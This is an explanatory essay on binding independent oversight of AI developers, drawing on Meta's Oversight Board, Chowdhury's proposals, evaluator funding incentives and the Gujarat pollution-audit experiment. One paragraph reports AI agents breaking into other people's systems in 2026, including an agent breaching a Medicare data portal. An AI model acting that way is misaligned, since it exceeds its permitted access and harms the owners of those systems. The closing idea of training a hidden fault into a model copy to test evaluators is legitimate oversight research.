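# Independent oversight boards with binding authority over AI developers

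## What a binding oversight board for AI developers is

An oversight board with binding authority is a body outside a company's management whose decisions the company must carry out. A board overseeing an AI developer (a company that trains and releases AI models) might decide whether the company can release a new model, which safety tests the model must pass first, or whether the company must change or withdraw a model that people already use. Most proposals cover only "frontier" developers, the few companies with the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

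Developers' own managers currently make nearly all of these decisions. Laws in California and New York require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and what their tests found. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes these requirements and argues for something stronger. Publication lets outsiders criticise a release but gives them no power to stop it.

The nearest working example of an outside board is the Oversight Board, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created to rule on whether individual posts stay up. Just Security, a law and policy journal, has described it as the only attempt so far at independent governance of a platform, but has listed its creation by the company as one of its flaws. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported in July 2026 that no company besides Meta had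 publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

### Terms

An **oversight board** is a standing body, outside a company's management, that reviews the company's decisions against stated standards. A press council, for example, takes complaints from readers who think a newspaper has printed something false, and compares the article with a published code. Permanence matters because a panel that a company convenes after a scandal and then disbands has no say in the next decision.

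A **binding decision** is one the company has a duty to carry out, whether that duty comes from a promise, a contract, company law, statute or treaty. Suppose a shop and a customer agree to let an arbitrator settle their dispute over a broken washing machine. If the arbitrator orders a refund, the shop owes the money even if it thinks the arbitrator's reasoning was poor.

A **recommendation** is advice that the company can reject, though it may have to respond publicly. Similarly, a head teacher can refuse a parents' council's request to start the school day later, but usually has to tell the parents why.

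A single board can issue both binding decisions and advisory ones. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes its decisions on individual content as binding on Meta, and its policy advice as something to which Meta must respond. A board described as "binding" may therefore have the last word only on single posts or chatbot answers, and an advisory role on the rules that govern them. The difference is large for AI developers because one decision about how to train a model affects every answer the model later gives.

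**Independence** means that an overseer can rule against those it oversees without losing money, office or access. A football referee is independent of the home club if the club does not pay the referee, cannot pick a friendlier one for the next match, and cannot keep the referee out of the stadium. Access is the easiest of the three to overlook. An overseer with a guaranteed budget and a fixed term still depends on a developer if it sees only the documents the developer chooses to hand over.

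**Capture** occurs when an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. For example, a food inspector who has visited the same restaurants for years may eat in them at a discount and start calling the owners the day before an inspection. Capture doesn't require a bribe or an order. Even a formally independent board with secure funding may drift towards the industry because its members came from there and hope to go back. Conversely, a board that depends on a company's money may rule against the company for years, until the company stops tolerating it.

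### Chowdhury's proposal of April 2023

In April 2023, WIRED published "AI Desperately Needs Global Oversight", an early and unusually blunt case for a binding board by Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team. The article was about generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Desperately Needs Global Oversight* (2023), a notice of the article from the Harvard centre where she was a fellow, summarises her main argument that no one government can deal with the social, economic and political disruption, academic and civil society groups cannot remedy it, and no corporation is willing or able to take it on.

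The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for global AI bodies, sets out the design. All companies that make or use generative AI at scale would fund the body, without restrictions or conditions. Industry would offer advice, but the body would make its own decisions, and companies would have to comply with them. It would oversee a model's development, release and use. It would build on recommendations from civil society and universities, and it could order a company to change a model's design or, if necessary, stop people using the model altogether.

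The unrestricted money is meant to protect the body's judgement. A company that pays for a particular inquiry can shape it. Paying into a common fund gives each company less leverage, and no single payer is indispensable. But a company that attaches no conditions to this year's payment can still refuse to pay next year. Preventing that would require someone with the power to make companies pay, and Chowdhury did not say who that would be.

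She drew on two existing bodies and conceded that both have faults. Meta's Oversight Board showed that a panel of outside experts can overrule a technology company. But Meta alone paid for it, which had led to accusations of corporate capture, and it dealt with the removal of posts, not the algorithms and policies behind them. Her other model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. She considered its weakness to be that it relies on member states to comply voluntarily and cooperate with its work.

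Combining the two models does not remove their faults, because a global board that got its money from companies and its reach from governments could depend on both. The nuclear precedent also suggests that such a board could develop too slowly to keep up with AI. Critics cited by the Institute for Law & AI point out that the IAEA began in 1957, adopted an early safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the 1968 treaty, and gained its stronger verification powers in 1997.

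Two months after her April article, Chowdhury proposed a weaker body. In *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing*, Chowdhury (2023) told the science committee of the US House of Representatives that the article had outlined "an IAEA for AI". She now recommended a global body that would respect national sovereignty, address only the biggest cross-border problems, and have "some degree of enforceability where appropriate". She no longer listed the power to halt a model. Its members would be governments, civil society and corporations. In April, corporations were only to give advice; as members, they might help decide their own cases. She may have changed her mind or adapted the idea for legislators. The April version raises the problem of a binding board most clearly.

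In her testimony, Chowdhury warned that outsiders cannot verify the effects of closed AI systems and have only anecdotes to rely on, so she asked for independent researchers to have access to the models. She also warned that few people are trained to audit algorithms objectively, and that technology companies often hire those who are. This shortage could lead to capture even if an overseer has secure funding and good legal powers, because it may still recruit from the companies it oversees, where the skilled people work.

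By July 2023 she had co-written a more conventional scheme with ten others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible organisation that would set international standards for advanced AI, help governments implement them, and perhaps monitor compliance, for example by inspecting large data centres. Governments would do much of the work that the April article gave to the global body.

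### Where an overseer's authority comes from

The April article clearly describes what the board could do to a company, but it is much less clear about why the company would have to obey. Existing overseers get their authority from four sources, and the source largely determines who can revoke that authority.

| Source of authority | Who can withdraw it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A company's promise | The company | Meta's Oversight Board |
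| Company law | Those with the power to amend the company's governing documents | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Statute | The legislature | FINRA, which polices US brokers |
| Treaty | The states that signed it | The IAEA |

A voluntary promise is the quickest way for a company to give an oversight board binding authority. Meta needed no law to create its Oversight Board, and no law obliges any other company to create one. The weakness of this arrangement is that the Board's funding depends on Meta's continuing support. When Meta committed more money, the Board announced it as a reaffirmation and thanked the company. A company can strengthen its promise by writing it into a contract, which a court may then enforce, but the company still chooses whether to sign and on what terms.

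Company law can give an oversight body power from inside the company. Directors have legal power over a company's managers, so whoever chooses most of the directors can ultimately get decisions carried out. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and according to Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority on Anthropic's board. The trust fits the definition of an oversight board only loosely, because it chooses directors and must then leave the daily decisions to them.

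A statute can make a board's authority binding whether or not the company consents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for example, is a private body that the brokerage industry funds. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes it as policing Wall Street under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA. A broker can appeal a FINRA ruling but cannot leave and keep trading with the public. Proposals for AI oversight often cite FINRA because it combines industry funding with legal compulsion, which people tend to assume are incompatible. Such a body is called a self-regulatory organisation.

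A treaty has the widest reach but the least direct effect on companies, because it binds only the states that join it and applies to a company only when its own government turns the treaty into domestic rules. One scheme in the Institute for Law & AI's review, from Robert Trager and others, deliberately leaves the regulation of companies to their home countries. An international body would certify that a country regulates its AI companies properly, and other countries would put up trade barriers against any country without the certificate. The review also notes that an agency like the IAEA is only as strong as the treaties behind it and the incentives states have to take part.

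Chowdhury's board does not fit neatly into any one row of the table. It has the reach of a treaty body, the funding of a company scheme, and a power to halt products that normally requires a statute. Mixing sources does not rule the board out, since FINRA does it too. But FINRA can do so because one national legislature and one federal agency back it, and there is no world legislature to back a global board.

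### Why the question is live in December 2026

For three years, binding oversight of AI developers was mostly a subject for policy papers. In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction, began to break into other people's systems. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents during cybersecurity tests in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Governments had meanwhile begun to improvise. In June, a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to pull two of its models, according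 to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Within about five weeks in June and July, the heads of three leading developers each proposed an overseer for their own industry. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block or reverse a model's release. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a standards body similar to FINRA. Sam Altman of OpenAI, in the Financial Times, called for a US-led international forum modeled partly on the IAEA.

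Industries rarely ask for a regulator, and not everyone took the AI industry's request at face value. Görgen (2026), a Brazilian government adviser, objected in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* that the companies to be regulated had designed the institutions in advance and that no legislature had voted on them.

A board may not be independent if the industry pays for it. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because testing frontier models takes expensive computing power and people with rare skills. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports another worry, that safety rules meant to restrain the largest companies could end up protecting them, because they have the lawyers and technical staff to handle a complicated certification process and smaller rivals do not.

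A binding board needs a way to enforce its decisions. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges the leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, to accept AI companies' offer of common standards only if governments and civil society help set them and the results are enforceable. Enforcement also depends on seeing what a developer is doing, which is difficult because developers train their models in data centres that outsiders rarely enter.

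Chowdhury and Altman have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for AI oversight. Others cited in the Institute for Law & AI's review doubt that inspectors could safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material, or that states would ever agree to such intrusive oversight.

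## How Meta's Oversight Board decides cases and binds the company

Meta's Oversight Board works rather like an appeal court. People who have lost a dispute with Meta over a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can ask the Board to overrule the company. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, amid public anger over the sharing of users' data with Cambridge Analytica and over hate speech in Myanmar. According to the Board's five-year report from December 2025, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company accepted that executives should not make such important decisions alone. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. It has 21 members from around the world, most of them known for work on free speech or human rights.

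### One case from appeal to answer

In September 2024 a Facebook user posted a video with an AI-generated voice imitating Ronaldo Nazário, a retired Brazilian footballer. The voice claimed that people could earn more by playing an online game than a schoolteacher or bus driver makes, but the link led to a different game. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough to fight celeb deepfake scams* reported that people flagged the advertisement as a scam more than 50 times and that it drew over 600,000 views. Meta eventually removed the advertisement but left up the original post.

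A user who wanted the post removed appealed to the Board. Under the bylaws that the Oversight Board (2025) issued in June, users must first exhaust Meta's own appeals and then have 15 days to apply. Either the person who posted the content or someone who reported it can apply. Meta can also refer cases it considers both significant and difficult, and the Board can decline them.

A committee of Board members chooses cases by majority vote and has up to 90 days to do so. Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported in spring 2026 that the Board had received millions of requests and issued about 200 decisions. According to the Oversight Board's *New Case on Scams Features AI Video of Brazilian Soccer Legend Ronaldo*, the committee looks for cases that could affect many users, are very important to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies.

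The Board's selection of the Ronaldo case on 6 February 2025 was enough to make Meta review the post again. Meta decided that the post broke its rule against posing as a famous person to defraud people, and removed it. In *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025), its public record of the case, Meta concedes that it had left the post up in error.

The Oversight Board's staff assign each standard case at random to a panel of five members, at least one of them from the region the post mainly affects. The Board does not publish their names. The panel meets in private, reads the user's statement and Meta's account of what it did and why, and can consult outside experts. Every panel member has to vote, and a majority decides if they cannot agree. The whole Board then sees the draft decision and can send the case to a new panel.

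The Board aims to publish a decision within 90 days of announcing a case, or within 30 if it is urgent. It missed that target with *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (Oversight Board, 2025), which is dated 5 June, 119 days after selection. (Meta's record has 22 May, which would also be late.) The Board overturned Meta's original decision to leave the post up. Meta normally has seven days to carry out a ruling, but it had already removed this post and took no further action on it.

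The Board also recommended that Meta give its ordinary reviewers, who handle posts in bulk, a list of signs that a celebrity endorsement is fake, such as sound that does not match the picture. Until then Meta had enforced the rule only when a post reached its specialist teams. Meta has 60 days to answer a recommendation and answered this one on 4 August, the sixtieth day after publication. Meta said it was "assessing the feasibility" of changes that would address the "spirit" of the recommendation.

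### What Meta must do and what it may refuse

Under the February 2023 version of the Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta must promptly carry out the Board's decision on each case unless doing so could break the law. The Board can order Meta to leave a post up, take it down, or change a designation, such as the one that puts a warning screen over a violent image. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it acts on them only where it judges this technically and operationally feasible, which gives it a large say in how widely a ruling applies.

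Beyond ruling on individual cases, the Board can only make recommendations. A panel can attach them to its ruling, and Meta can ask the Board for a policy advisory opinion, which is longer advice about a rule. Meta must respond to this advice but need not follow it. The Board cannot hear some disputes, including those over private messages, spam, copyright and anything on WhatsApp.

The Board can also get results without using its binding power, as its *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) shows. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta did not review it. After one of them appealed, Meta at first defended the post. The Board noticed obvious signs of deception and asked who was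 behind the page. Meta investigated and found that the people running the page had broken its rules on fake identities and artificial engagement. It disabled three accounts, which removed the page and the video before the Board ruled in March 2026 that the video should have carried a "High Risk AI" label.

The Board's questions in the Haifa case led Meta to act, and Meta answered all of them, though it could have declined. Under the bylaws, Meta can refuse a request for information if it decides that the Board does not reasonably need the information, or if it has legal, privacy or safety concerns.

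An Instagram post from Brazil celebrated older lesbian couples, and Meta removed it as hate speech because it contained a slur that the user was using with pride. The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram* reported that Meta restored this post, too, once the Board selected the case, and that the Board then ruled that the removal had been wrong.

A ruling affects the post itself more when Meta stands by its decision until the Board rules, as it did with two AI videos in 2026. One showed a young health campaigner giving absurd diet advice that she had never given. Meta left it up because its rule on manipulated images did not cover invented behaviour. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) records that the Board took the case on 18 June and overturned the decision on 17 September, and that Meta promised to comply within seven days.

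The other video faked a Scottish Labour councillor making remarks about refugees and rape. In Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the company argued that the video seemed intended as comedy and that its claim concerned only some refugees. TecnoAndroid's *Meta deve rimuovere il deepfake, l'Oversight Board ribalta la scelta* reported that a majority of the Board ordered the video's removal as an attack on refugees in general. A minority thought that the target was the councillor's supposed opinions, and that political speech deserved more protection. Meta had to obey the majority even though the Board was divided.

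### The company, the trust and the Board

Meta funds the Oversight Board by paying into an irrevocable trust, which holds money that the giver has set aside for a stated purpose and cannot take back. The Board's *How We Are Governed* explains that the trust owns a separate company, which employs the staff. The company also signs contracts with the members, pays them and sells the Board's services to Meta. Members' pay cannot depend on how they vote.

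Meta chooses between three and six individual trustees and one corporate trustee. The individual trustees and the Board's co-chairs together manage the company that the trust owns and approve the Board's budget. The Board picks candidates for membership, and the individual trustees formally appoint them. These trustees can remove a member for breaching the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in all.

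Under this arrangement, a Meta executive who dislikes a decision cannot sack the panel or recover money already in the trust. But the trustees have to ask Meta for more when funds run low, and Meta decides how much to give after reading the trust's reports on how well the Board is working.

Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the individual trustees. Meta therefore cannot rewrite the charter on its own to take away the Board's power over posts, and the Board cannot rewrite it to take on new work without Meta's agreement.

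### The money

| Announced | Amount | Intended to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | The Board's launch and first years |
| 2022 | $150 million | Three years |
| 2024 | $30 million, or at least $30 million a year for three years | Operations through 2027 |
| May 2026 | $13 million | Operations through 2028 |

The first two amounts are undisputed. The Oversight Board published both in 2022, and Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) described the second as a three-year commitment.

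Accounts of the Oversight Board's 2024 funding differ by a factor of three. In its annual report for that year, the Board described "a contribution of $30 million" that would top up the trust and fund operations through 2027. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reported at least $30 million in each of the next three years, citing a blog post from the Board.

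Reports differ on the size of the May 2026 top-up because Reuters published two versions of its story. Reuters first reported that the Oversight Board had not disclosed the amount, and later that the Board said it had secured $13 million. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* repeated the figure. The announcement on the Board's website gives no amount, so the $13 million figure comes from what the Board told Reuters.

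The May top-up may partly have fulfilled an earlier commitment. Before the announcement, a Meta spokesperson had told Engadget that the company was already committed to funding the Board through 2028. A source told the outlet that Meta had so far paid only half of a reduced sum for that year.

Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, had signalled further cuts for the next two years, and had told members that it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Staff expected layoffs. The Board had described its operations as funded through 2027, so Meta's ability to make these cuts suggests that some of the money had been promised but not yet paid into the Board's irrevocable trust, which protects only the money it has received.

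### What the 75% figure means

By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's account, Meta has kept its promise to carry out the decisions. Compliance with the recommendations is harder to measure. Board members Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos wrote in Tech Policy Press that, by the Board's count, Meta had adopted roughly 75% of them "either whole or in part". The Board's five-year report describes Meta as "implementing" 75%, without that qualification, and MediaPost used the same word. Engadget more carefully said that Meta had agreed to at least some changes in response to 75% of the recommendations.

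The Board's own data team counts which recommendations Meta has implemented, and it asks Meta for proof of each change. In the Ronaldo case, for example, the Board said it would count its recommendation as implemented only when Meta had updated both its public rules and its private instructions to reviewers. This is a sensible test, but the Board still depends on Meta for much of the evidence.

The single percentage also counts minor and major changes equally. One advisory opinion contained 32 recommendations, about a tenth of the total. It covered cross-check, a programme that gives posts by prominent users an extra review before Meta removes them. A company could reach a high score by accepting many easy requests and refusing a few difficult ones. Meta has declined some recommendations that would have exposed its performance. After Meta wrongly removed posts about abortion, the Board asked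 the company to publish regular data on how accurately it enforces its rule on violence and incitement. By December 2025 Meta had not done so.

Even a recommendation that Meta fully adopts may change little. In 2023 the Board asked Meta for a framework to judge its efforts to protect elections, and in June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had one. The Board welcomed this but said it had not yet seen the framework in use. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, Meta's automated systems took down accounts belonging to "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump. The Board said it was "unclear" why Meta's election efforts had not fixed the problem faster, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026).

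Meta keeps a separate tally. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. This figure measures whether Meta met its duty to respond, which a refusal also satisfies. Turner also praises the Board as an "industry-leading model". Both tallies come from interested parties, since the Board wants to show that it has influence and Meta wants to show that it listens.

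Some results are more concrete than either tally. Meta agreed that Iranian protesters who wrote "marg bar Khamenei" (roughly "down with Khamenei") were using a political slogan, not making a threat. Instagram posts with the phrase rose by 29% across the accounts the Board measured. After the cross-check opinion, Meta cut by 96% the time it took to resolve 90% of the reviews in the programme's queues. Turner reported that Meta now tells nearly all affected users when it restricts their posts under local law. These numbers also come from Meta or the Board, but they describe changes that users would notice and that no ruling on a single post could have produced.

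### The decisions Meta kept for itself

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hate speech. Meta had sometimes asked the Board for advice on major policy changes, but Engadget reported that it did not do so this time. The charter gave the Board no way to object beforehand. The Board judges posts against policies and values that Meta itself writes.

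The effect on the Board's work became visible in April 2025, when it ruled on two posts about transgender people. NZ Herald's *Anti-trans posts pass muster under Meta's new hate-speech rules* called this the first major test of the new policy. The Board let both posts stand because it found they broke neither the new rules nor the old ones, though a minority thought they would have broken the old ones. GLAAD, an LGBTQ+ advocacy group, said the ruling showed that Meta welcomed hatred of transgender people. A lawyer at a conservative women's group replied that the posts were not hate speech and that people should be free to discuss the subject. The Board also criticised Meta's policy changes more widely, but this criticism was only advisory.

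Meta did later ask for guidance on one part of the change, its plan to expand Community Notes beyond the United States. Under this system, users rather than professional fact-checkers add context to misleading posts. The Board replied in March 2026 with a long list of places where the system could do harm, including countries at war or close to an election. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) noted that the Board did not tell Meta to halt the expansion. Meta can also withdraw a request for guidance, as it did in May 2022 with one on posts about the war in Ukraine. The Board called that withdrawal "disappointing".

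At the end of 2025, users still could not appeal the suspension of a whole account to the Board, although it had ruled on Donald Trump's suspension in its first year. The Board published its first ruling on permanently disabled accounts in June 2026, according to MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). When the No Kings accounts disappeared four months later, the Board issued a public statement in response. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reported that the Board also complained about technical restrictions on a presidential candidate's accounts in Brazil. The same week, Brazil's top electoral court gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it was treating the candidates equally.

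Critics have long complained that the Board is too slow, and roughly 40 decisions a year cannot correct much on platforms with billions of users. Its defenders see the rulings as a way to make the company more transparent. The Board can question Meta, publish what it learns and embarrass the company into changing a rule that affects millions of posts. The cases above support both views. The Board has been most effective at correcting errors that Meta was willing to admit, and least effective against changes that Zuckerberg himself wanted. It concedes in its five-year report that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

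### The attempt to bring the model to AI

Meta and the Board had hoped from the start that other platforms would join, but none did. Generative AI then gave the Board a new set of possible clients. In Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*, co-chair Paolo Carozza described "really preliminary" conversations with other technology companies. According to a later Engadget report, some AI companies have privately signalled that they are open to working with the Board.

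The Board cannot work for other companies unless Meta agrees to change the Board's governing documents. The Board opened talks about this in autumn 2025, but by spring 2026 Meta had not said whether it would consent. Meta had readily approved an earlier change that let the trust fund a new body to settle moderation disputes in Europe. Working for AI companies is more awkward because Meta competes with the likely clients, and Board members have spent years hearing confidential details of how Meta works. Platformer reported that one option under discussion was a break with Meta, in which the trust would set up a new entity to serve other companies.

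The Board can still publish advice that no company has asked for. Carozza (2026), in *What We're Working on Next*, promised more guidance for the whole industry, with a focus on AI and young people. In May the Board began a study of chatbots for 13 to 17-year-olds. Its *Governing Chatbots for 13 - 17 Year Olds* (2026) asked the public about age limits, parental controls and how well chatbots handle risky conversations in less common languages. The resulting white paper had not been published by the end of October. No AI developer has committed even to responding to it, so it will carry less weight than an ordinary recommendation to Meta.

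Board members have argued that AI companies need boards of their own. One of them, Suzanne Nossel, made the case in an analysis of the "constitution" that Anthropic published to set out how its Claude models should behave. Yoshino and Lemos summarise her as arguing that the constitution has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users. Nossel told Engadget that she was not pitching the Board's services to Anthropic, though members clearly have an interest in a wider role for the Board.

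Yoshino and Lemos set out minimum conditions for such a board in July 2026. Its funding should be irrevocable. Its members should come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. It should have a duty to act and a defined remit that can adapt to new problems. It should publish reasoned decisions and separate binding decisions from advice, and the company should have to respond publicly to both.

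Meta's Board meets most of these conditions on paper, so its troubles help show whether the conditions are sufficient. Irrevocable funding did not prevent the cuts of 2026. A stronger condition would require the company to pay several years in advance, or have someone else set the amount. Yoshino and Lemos also want standards that a company cannot change for day-to-day convenience, and suggest Meta's community standards as one possible example. Yet Meta rewrote part of those standards in January 2025 without consulting the Board. Their other suggestion, international human rights law, is harder for a company to change but offers much less guidance on questions such as whether a model is too good at finding security flaws. Their minimum list also omits a right to see the company's internal information, although the Haifa case depended on access to it.

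### What a "case" would be for an AI model

A post suits this kind of review because it is a single item, the Board has only a few options, and Meta can carry out any of them within a week. An AI model has no such obvious unit to review. Yoshino and Lemos want boards that "take specific decisions", but they don't specify what the decisions would be about.

One option is for a board to rule on a single answer. Suppose a chatbot gives a 15-year-old dangerous advice about dieting. A board could find that the answer breached the developer's published rules, but there would be no post to take down, because the answer appears only in one person's chat. The model will also write a slightly different answer for the next teenager who asks. Meta can search for identical copies of a video, but an AI developer would have to change the model, its standing instructions or the filters around it, and any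 of these changes could alter the answers that many other people get.

The board could instead rule on how the developer should change the model. That would address the cause, but Meta's Board can only recommend measures of this kind. In the Haifa case, the binding part of its decision concerned one label on one video, while its advice covered detection tools, watermarks and a new set of rules. If the board could issue binding orders to change a model, it would in effect help design the product, and it would need engineers to test whether a fix for dieting advice had made the model useless to a nurse.

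Banning a user is easier to review because it involves one person and one decision that the company can reverse, as with the disabled accounts the Board took up in June 2026. But a fair process for banned users would do little about the dangers that lead people to propose binding oversight of AI.

Decisions about releasing a model fit this format reasonably well, because a board can answer yes, no or not yet. However, under the Board's ordinary deadlines, a case can take 202 days from Meta's final decision to the date by which it must comply, and a developer may have moved on to another model by then. The 30-day procedure would be more practical, but at present the Board can use it only if Meta asks or consents. Users also send the Board millions of complaints that Meta cannot suppress, whereas nobody outside the developer has used an unreleased model. Unless the developer had to submit every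 release, the board would see only those the developer chose to refer.

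## Who pays the overseer, and what that does to its judgement

A company that pays for its own oversight can pressure the overseer in three ways. It can choose an overseer it expects to be lenient, cut the overseer's funding, or leave the scheme. A scheme can give a company one of these powers and withhold the others, though debates about industry funding often treat them as one.

Meta has no say in which Oversight Board members hear a case, but it reportedly cut the Board's funding in 2026 and has discussed ending it. US brokers pay FINRA's fees and cannot leave FINRA while they deal with the public. METR is a nonprofit evaluator, an outside organisation that tests AI models or audits a developer's safety practices. The AI companies that cooperate with METR do not pay it, but they can stop cooperating at any time.

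A company that can choose its evaluator can put pressure on all of them without making threats, because they will notice if the work goes to whoever has written the gentlest reports. The power to cut an overseer's funding matters after an adverse report is out, or while the overseer is deciding whether to write one. A company does the most damage by leaving the oversight arrangement, because the overseer loses its access as well as any income, and the public stops learning what the company is doing.

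### What an honest report costs: an invented example

Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer, which renews the contract 90% of the time after a favourable report and 50% of the time after an adverse one. The evaluator can then expect an average of $1.8 million next year after a favourable report and $1 million after an adverse one. An adverse report therefore costs it $0.8 million on average, even if the developer never mentions renewal.

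Suppose all developers pay into a common pool, and an administrator assigns evaluators at random for a flat fee. An evaluator's chance of work next year is then the same whatever it writes, so it can expect to lose no income by being candid.

That cost is zero only if the developers stay in the pool. Suppose five developers each pay in $2 million, the pool supports five evaluators equally, and an adverse report makes the developer it covers 40 percentage points more likely to quit. If that developer quits, each evaluator loses $400,000, so the report's author expects to lose $160,000. This is a fifth of the original cost, but the other four evaluators expect to lose the same amount and may resent their colleague's honesty.

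Checking the evaluator's work is an expensive substitute for a pool. If a second team repeats one evaluation in five and always catches a softened report when it does, honest reporting is more profitable only if the evaluator stands to lose more than $4 million, or two years of fees from the client, each time it is caught.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that financial incentives change what overseers report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their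 certificate for a false report.

Despite these precautions, by 2009 the plants, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so auditors were probably making up at least some of their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied all 473 small and medium-sized plants subject to these private audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 to the new arrangement for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

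In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

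Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The worst figures were for particulates, the fine soot and dust from boilers. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports that auditors found 7% of plants over the particulate limit when 59% were. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass.

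Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% by J-PAL's calculation, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Plants had good reason to worry about honest readings, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity at almost 10% of plants in the year before the experiment.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so better auditors do not explain the result.

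Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with rechecks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

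Auditors were still not completely honest under the new system. The team's longer report for the funder 3ie, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives the share of particulate readings that fell just under the legal limit. Under the old system, this was 73% of auditors' readings but only 19% of rechecks. Under the new system, the figures were 39% and 14%.

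Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, plants still pay a fixed price for their audits, but software now assigns the auditors at random, so plants can no longer choose their own.

### Would it work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries, but J-PAL considers it reasonable to assume that similar reforms would produce similar results in other audit markets. An AI evaluator hired by a developer has the same conflict of interest, but the recheck is harder to transfer to AI.

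A softened report on whether a model can help with a cyberattack could pass for an honest difference in method, because two teams may get different results if one works longer or has better tools. Chimney readings are easier to check, since teams with the same instruments should get roughly the same result from the same chimney. Repeating the AI tests would also cost far more than the rechecks in Gujarat, which came to about $180 per plant per year.

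Duflo and colleagues discuss a theoretical remedy that may suit AI better than it suited Gujarat. The economist David Rahman proposed secretly changing the thing an inspector is supposed to measure, as when a shop owner slips an extra $20 into the till to see whether the cashier reports it. In Gujarat, that would have meant encouraging factories to pollute. With AI, an administrator could train a harmless hidden fault into a copy of a model and see which evaluators find and report it.

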